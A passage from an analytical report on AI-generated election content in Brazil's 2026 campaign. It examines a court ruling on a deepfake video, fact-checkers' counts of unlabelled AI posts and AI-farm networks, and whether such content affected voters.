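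He refused the wider block because it could also block journalism, political criticism and discussion of the case. The Liberal Party could ask again if it identified particular copies or showed that people were spreading them in a coordinated way. The limit was sensible, especially as he would have accepted the video with a notice.

On 14 August, two months after Farias posted the video, the full court unanimously upheld the injunction. In his vote, Mendonça gave examples of the difference between political criticism and a factual charge, which does not depend on how harsh the language is. A general claim that a candidate is close to criminals or tolerates them may be criticism of alliances and policies, but a claim that the candidate took money from a criminal organisation or attended a meeting with its members is a factual charge.

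The distinction is useful, but insults often fall between the two categories. The caption also called the family *quadrilheira*, roughly "gangster", which could be ordinary political abuse or an accusation of belonging to a criminal gang, one of the factual charges Mendonça listed. He did not have to decide which it was, because the missing notice was enough to justify the order.

Floriano de Azevedo Marques agreed with the result but wanted a stricter basis for it. In his view, failing to disclose AI and inventing speech for electoral purposes are each unlawful, whether or not anyone could be misled. He would have applied the deepfake ban as well as the labelling rule.

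The September ruling strengthened his point about this video, even though he dissented from its general approach. Mendonça had found that the video realistically depicted living people and was negative campaigning against a candidate. Those findings come very close to the court's later definition of a deepfake that is banned even if labelled. Farias could therefore have broken the law in September even if he had followed Mendonça's order exactly and reposted the match with a prominent AI notice.

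## How much AI-made content circulated, and did it follow the rules?

Judges saw only the AI material that somebody brought to them, so fact-checkers and researchers had to look for the rest. The fact-checking agency Lupa did so throughout the campaign with a tracker called VigIA. On 24 October, the day before the runoff, The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts, 54% Unlabeled* (2026) reported that Lupa had counted 1,423 AI-made election posts since 16 August and that 54 percent of them had no label. That is about 770 unlabelled posts, or 11 a day.

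### How Lupa found the posts

Lupa's researchers logged political posts that looked suspicious. They ran the images and videos through three detection tools, in partnership with Recod.ai, an AI laboratory at the State University of Campinas, and then assessed the results themselves. By 28 September, six days before the first round, Lupa had logged 1,941 posts, analysed 972 of them and confirmed the use of AI in 920 (Bezerra, 2026, *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*).

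Half of the posts were therefore still unchecked. If AI had made about 95 percent of those too, the full list would have contained some 1,840 AI posts, well above the total Lupa reached nearly four weeks later. Lupa's total depended partly on how fast the team could work. It rose by about 500 between 28 September and 24 October, but some of those posts may date from August or September, so the rise doesn't measure how much new AI material appeared before the runoff.

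The high confirmation rate also suggests that the researchers were mostly logging fairly obvious cases, since a forgery that aroused no suspicion would not be logged. Lupa had seen this problem before the campaign, in a study with the São Paulo university FAAP that found at least 40 viral AI videos and images between February and June. Detection tools often failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026). Having people check the tools' results helps only with posts that someone has already picked out.

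Private messages are a larger gap in the count. Crítica's *Levantamento aponta uso de IA sem identificação por candidatos* (2026) reported that Lupa collected posts from messaging apps as well as social networks. Researchers can follow public channels on these apps, but they can't search private WhatsApp groups, where a great deal of Brazilian political material circulates. The count is therefore a poor guide to total circulation. The gap matters less for counting breaches, because the advertising rules mostly don't apply to private groups.

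There is also no figure for all election posts, so Lupa's total of 1,423 doesn't show whether AI material was a noticeable part of what voters saw or a tiny fraction of it.

### Who posted the material, and whom it showed

Of the 920 posts that Lupa had confirmed by 28 September, 414 (45%) promoted a candidacy. About a quarter attacked a candidate or someone else, and a similar share was humour or satire.

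Lula appeared in 379 of the posts and Flávio Bolsonaro in 190. Earlier, when the figures were 115 and 56, A Crítica misleadingly called the two men the main victims of false AI content. By late September, 40 percent of the posts showing Flávio Bolsonaro favoured his candidacy, and another 28 percent were humour or satire. Of the posts showing Lula, 34 percent were attacks and 39 percent were jokes. This difference doesn't prove that one side used AI more aggressively, because a sitting president is an obvious subject for satire.

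Lupa classified 554 of the 920 posts as deepfakes, meaning they made a real person appear to say or do something that person had not said or done. Candidates and parties published only 29 of these. The other 525 came from ordinary users, which in this breakdown included anonymous accounts.

The official accounts published 24.5 percent of the AI posts, or about 225. If the 29 deepfakes came from those accounts, about one in eight of their AI posts was a deepfake, compared with about three in four among other users. Campaigns may have avoided deepfakes because they feared losing a candidacy, or they may have been content to let sympathisers publish them. Beatriz Farrugia, who was responsible for Lupa's report, saw the number of ordinary and anonymous users as a challenge for enforcement because they are hard to identify.

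Lupa's definition of a deepfake differs from the TSE's, so its 554 posts are not a count of unlawful deepfakes. Lupa included still images, which the ban in paragraph 1 of article 9-C doesn't cover, and its definition doesn't require realism. Its definition is also narrower in one respect, because it covers only real people. A realistic video of an invented doctor praising a governor would be a deepfake for the TSE but not for Lupa.

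### How many of the unlabelled posts broke the rules?

On 28 September, 549 of the 920 posts had no label. Bezerra described them as lacking the required notice, but some may not have needed one. The resolution requires a notice only on campaign advertising, and a satirist's AI picture of both candidates in a boxing ring isn't necessarily advertising for either. Some of the campaigns' own edits are also exempt.

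The clearest breaches are among the 75 unlabelled posts from candidates and parties, because nearly everything they publish during a campaign is advertising. Those 75 were about 14 percent of the unlabelled posts. If that share held until 24 October, roughly 105 of the 770 unlabelled posts came from candidates and parties, which is a reasonable estimate of the number most likely to be unlawful. The true number of breaches is probably higher because some supporters' posts also count as advertising, but it is very unlikely to be all 770.

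Official accounts had labelled about two-thirds of their AI posts, compared with about one-third for other users. In early September, Lupa's founder, Cristina Tardáguila, stressed that candidates and parties have a duty to tell voters when they use AI. By then, Lupa had found 37 unlabelled AI posts on their accounts in the first eleven days of the campaign. That total only doubled over the next month, while the number of confirmed AI posts more than tripled. Campaigns may have become more careful, or Lupa may have checked the official accounts first.

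The overall share of unlabelled posts also fell, from 60 percent in late September to 54 percent in late October, which implies that only about 44 percent of the posts Lupa added in between lacked a label. Users and platforms may have got better at labelling, perhaps under pressure from the TSE's orders to Meta in mid-October. A larger share of official accounts in the later batch would also have lowered the figure.

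Some of the labelled posts were probably also unlawful, since labelling a deepfake doesn't make it legal. Lupa's 54 percent therefore measures disclosure and is only loosely related to the number of violations.

### What researchers found before the campaign

Data Privacy Brasil, a digital-rights organisation, and Aláfia Lab, the research group behind the chatbot survey, run a joint observatory on AI in elections. They identified 413 political uses of AI on social media between 1 January and mid-August, and classified 250 as satire and 163 as disinformation (Balduino, 2026, *Flávio e PL lideram uso indevido de IA, diz observatório*).

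They also classified 81 percent of the 413 items as deepfakes. Since 60 percent were satire, at least 170 items must have been both. "Deepfake" usually suggests deception, but many of these deepfakes were jokes about politicians.

| Count | Period | AI items | Without a label | Platform with the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | 1 January to mid-August | 413 | 63% | Instagram, 50% of items |
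| Lupa, first batch | 16 to 26 August | 282 | – | Facebook, 202 posts |
| Lupa | 16 August to 28 September | 920 | 60% | – |
| Lupa | 16 August to 24 October | 1,423 | 54% | – |

The two teams' counts differed sharply by platform. Lupa's first batch came overwhelmingly from Facebook, with 62 posts from Instagram. The observatory found half of its cases on Instagram, 21 percent on TikTok, 16 percent on X and only a few on Facebook, according to Bahia Notícias' *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA*. AI material is unlikely to have moved from one network to another within days of the campaign's start. More likely, each team found the most where it searched the most, so neither count is a good basis for ranking platforms.

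The observatory found 1.8 cases a day and Lupa found about 21 a day up to 28 September, but they used different methods, so the difference doesn't show that AI content jumped on 16 August. Campaigning surely increased the amount, but these figures can't show whether it doubled or rose tenfold.

Politicians and parties published 145 of the observatory's 413 items. Flávio Bolsonaro published 13, the most of any politician, followed by the federal deputy Mário Frias, also of the Liberal Party, with 10. The Liberal Party published 28, the most of any party, while the Workers' Party published four. Balduino presented these posts as improper uses of AI, while Bahia Notícias described them only as synthetic content. The difference matters because a labelled cartoon would be synthetic content without being an improper use of AI.

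Not every unlabelled post in this period was unlawful, although both articles compare them with the TSE's rules. Nearly all the posts predate the official campaign, when the duty to label applied to political content only insofar as it was applicable. The observatory's figures are better evidence of habits than of lawbreaking. They show that, for months before the campaign, people who made AI material about politics mostly didn't disclose it.

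### What spread most widely

Fake endorsements were the most common use of AI in the campaign, according to Verificado's *Cómo la inteligencia artificial está influyendo en la desinformación electoral en Brasil* (2026). Deepfakes with millions of views showed people apparently backing one candidate or the other. Bezerra also listed made-up celebrity endorsements among the most frequent cases in Lupa's tracker. The format had already appeared in the Fortaleza case. It suits AI because the message is short and persuades mainly through the celebrity's face, and the celebrity may not notice for days.

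Another frequent type used journalists, with some videos imitating real presenters delivering false news. Capoccia (2026), in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione*, reported that both political camps spread these, along with AI avatars of analysts who don't exist. Imitating a known presenter exploits that person's credibility. An invented analyst lacks that advantage, but the video is harder to expose because there is no real person to deny it, which would be the easiest way.

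The best-documented case was a network of 255 profiles. *Fazendas de IA inflam pauta da extrema direita com 255 perfis* (Bortolon, 2026), an investigation for the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, found that they had published more than a thousand posts and collected 58 million views. These "AI farms" promoted the Bolsonaro family, attacked the Supreme Federal Court, and used collaborations to extend their posts' reach. This one network had published more posts than the 920 that Lupa had confirmed nationwide by 28 September. The two totals may cover different periods and kinds of post, but the comparison suggests that a tracker of individual posts can miss many of them.

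The case also gives a rough idea of how long a response could take. Bortolon's investigation appeared on 23 September. On 16 October, after the first round, the TSE ordered Meta to finish investigating 255 profiles. These are probably the ones Bortolon reported on, since the number matches and Lula's coalition had complained of an inauthentic network. The court later found that Meta had complied late. Even if Meta had acted the same day, the profiles would have had more than three weeks to operate after the press exposed them.

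A single post could end up in court with a much smaller audience. Lindbergh Farias's football video had roughly half as many views as the average post in the network when the Liberal Party complained about it.

The observatory considered manipulations used to attack women among the most serious cases before the campaign. It found altered images of Érika Hilton, a left-wing federal deputy, and a deepfake of Michelle Bolsonaro, the former first lady. Six other cases were online scams that used politicians' images. Such scams may have no electoral purpose, but they still appear in a count of political AI content.

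### How 2026 compares with 2024

The municipal elections of October 2024 were the first under the TSE's AI rules. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI in the 2024 Brazilian elections* (2024) notes concerns about AI's effect on disinformation and describes how the observatory mapped the use of AI by campaigns and citizens, through monitoring and active searches on platforms. In a guide for journalists, ITS Rio described 2026 as Brazil's first general election amid mass adoption of generative AI.

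Comparing the raw totals for 2024 and 2026 would not mean much. In 2024 more than five thousand cities each held their own contest, so a fake of a local candidate might interest only a few thousand people and never reach a national fact-checker, whereas the two main targets in 2026 were known nationwide.

The number of AI-made fakes found by the fact-checker Lupa rose by 308 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026). Their share of all false content Lupa checked rose from under 5 percent to about 26 percent. Better and cheaper tools are the obvious explanation, because 2025 had no regular elections to drive demand. Fewer than half of the cases were political.

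### Did it change what people believed or how they voted?

The AI farms' 58 million views can't be compared directly with Brazil's roughly 158 million eligible voters, because one person can account for many views. If viewers watched ten of the network's videos each on average, the network would have reached about 5.8 million people, many of whom presumably already liked the Bolsonaro family. Some views may also have come from bots, people abroad or users who scrolled past after a second.

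Showing that AI content affected voters is even harder than measuring its audience. The OECD's AI-generated summary stated that the viral items of early 2026 "misled voters", but Lupa and FAAP's count of viral posts can't establish that. Researchers would have to ask people what they believed before and after seeing a fake, or compare viewers with similar people who had not seen it. Neither the counts by Lupa and the observatory nor Bortolon's investigation included such a test.

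The result doesn't show whether the attacks changed votes either. Lula was the most frequent target and won, but he might have won by more without the attacks, or they might have made no difference. His margin was about 4.4 million votes, so some 2.2 million people would have had to switch sides to reverse the outcome. Months of repeated messages from many accounts could more plausibly have moved that many people than a handful of fake videos could, but researchers also find that kind of influence the hardest to measure.

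The American experiment showed that labelled AI messages can persuade people, but many of its participants had no firm view on the issue being argued. By October, most Brazilians had held firm opinions of Lula and the Bolsonaros for years.

### Was AI the main problem?

Those who saw AI as a serious strain had a good argument that didn't depend on whether it changed votes. Kaiser (2026) argued in *Inteligência artificial e democracia* that a written ban is not enough when content circulates faster than the electoral courts can respond. Lupa's tracker supports this. Courts can fine candidates, but most of the deepfakes it recorded came from ordinary or anonymous users. Identifying even one of them takes time, and more posts can be made in the meantime with almost no effort.

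There is also a strong case for worrying more about ordinary falsehoods. In 2025, even after the sharp rise in AI fakes, about three-quarters of the false content that Lupa checked did not involve AI. In July 2026 O Popular reported on another Lupa study, which covered the last five election cycles. Only 34 percent of the politicians' statements that fact-checkers had examined were completely true, though fact-checkers tend to choose doubtful statements, so the figure doesn't represent everything politicians say. The study also found a shift from outright lies to omissions, exaggerations and selective clips of real material. Neither the labeling rules nor the deepfake ban applies to genuine clips that have been cut misleadingly.

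*Desinformação eleitoral no Brasil* (Silva, Bueno and Reis, 2026) mapped the false claims that the fact-checking site Fato ou Boato examined during the 2022 and 2024 elections. It found that stories of electoral fraud persisted and that politicians' speeches helped to spread falsehoods.

The same thing happened after the 2026 runoff, when claims about the extension of voting misled people by leaving out facts, which didn't require AI. The extension was real, and lawyers disagreed about whether it was legal. Flávio Bolsonaro attacked it, although Capoccia reported that his own campaign had also asked for more time because of heavy rain. US president Donald Trump called the election rigged, and the claim soon reached Italian social media.

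On this evidence, ordinary falsehoods were probably a greater threat to trust in the result than AI content, but AI content put more strain on the people enforcing the rules. The two overlap when an AI-generated newsreader repeats an old rumour about voting machines. A judge can order the video's removal because the newsreader is fake, but viewers may still believe the rumour.
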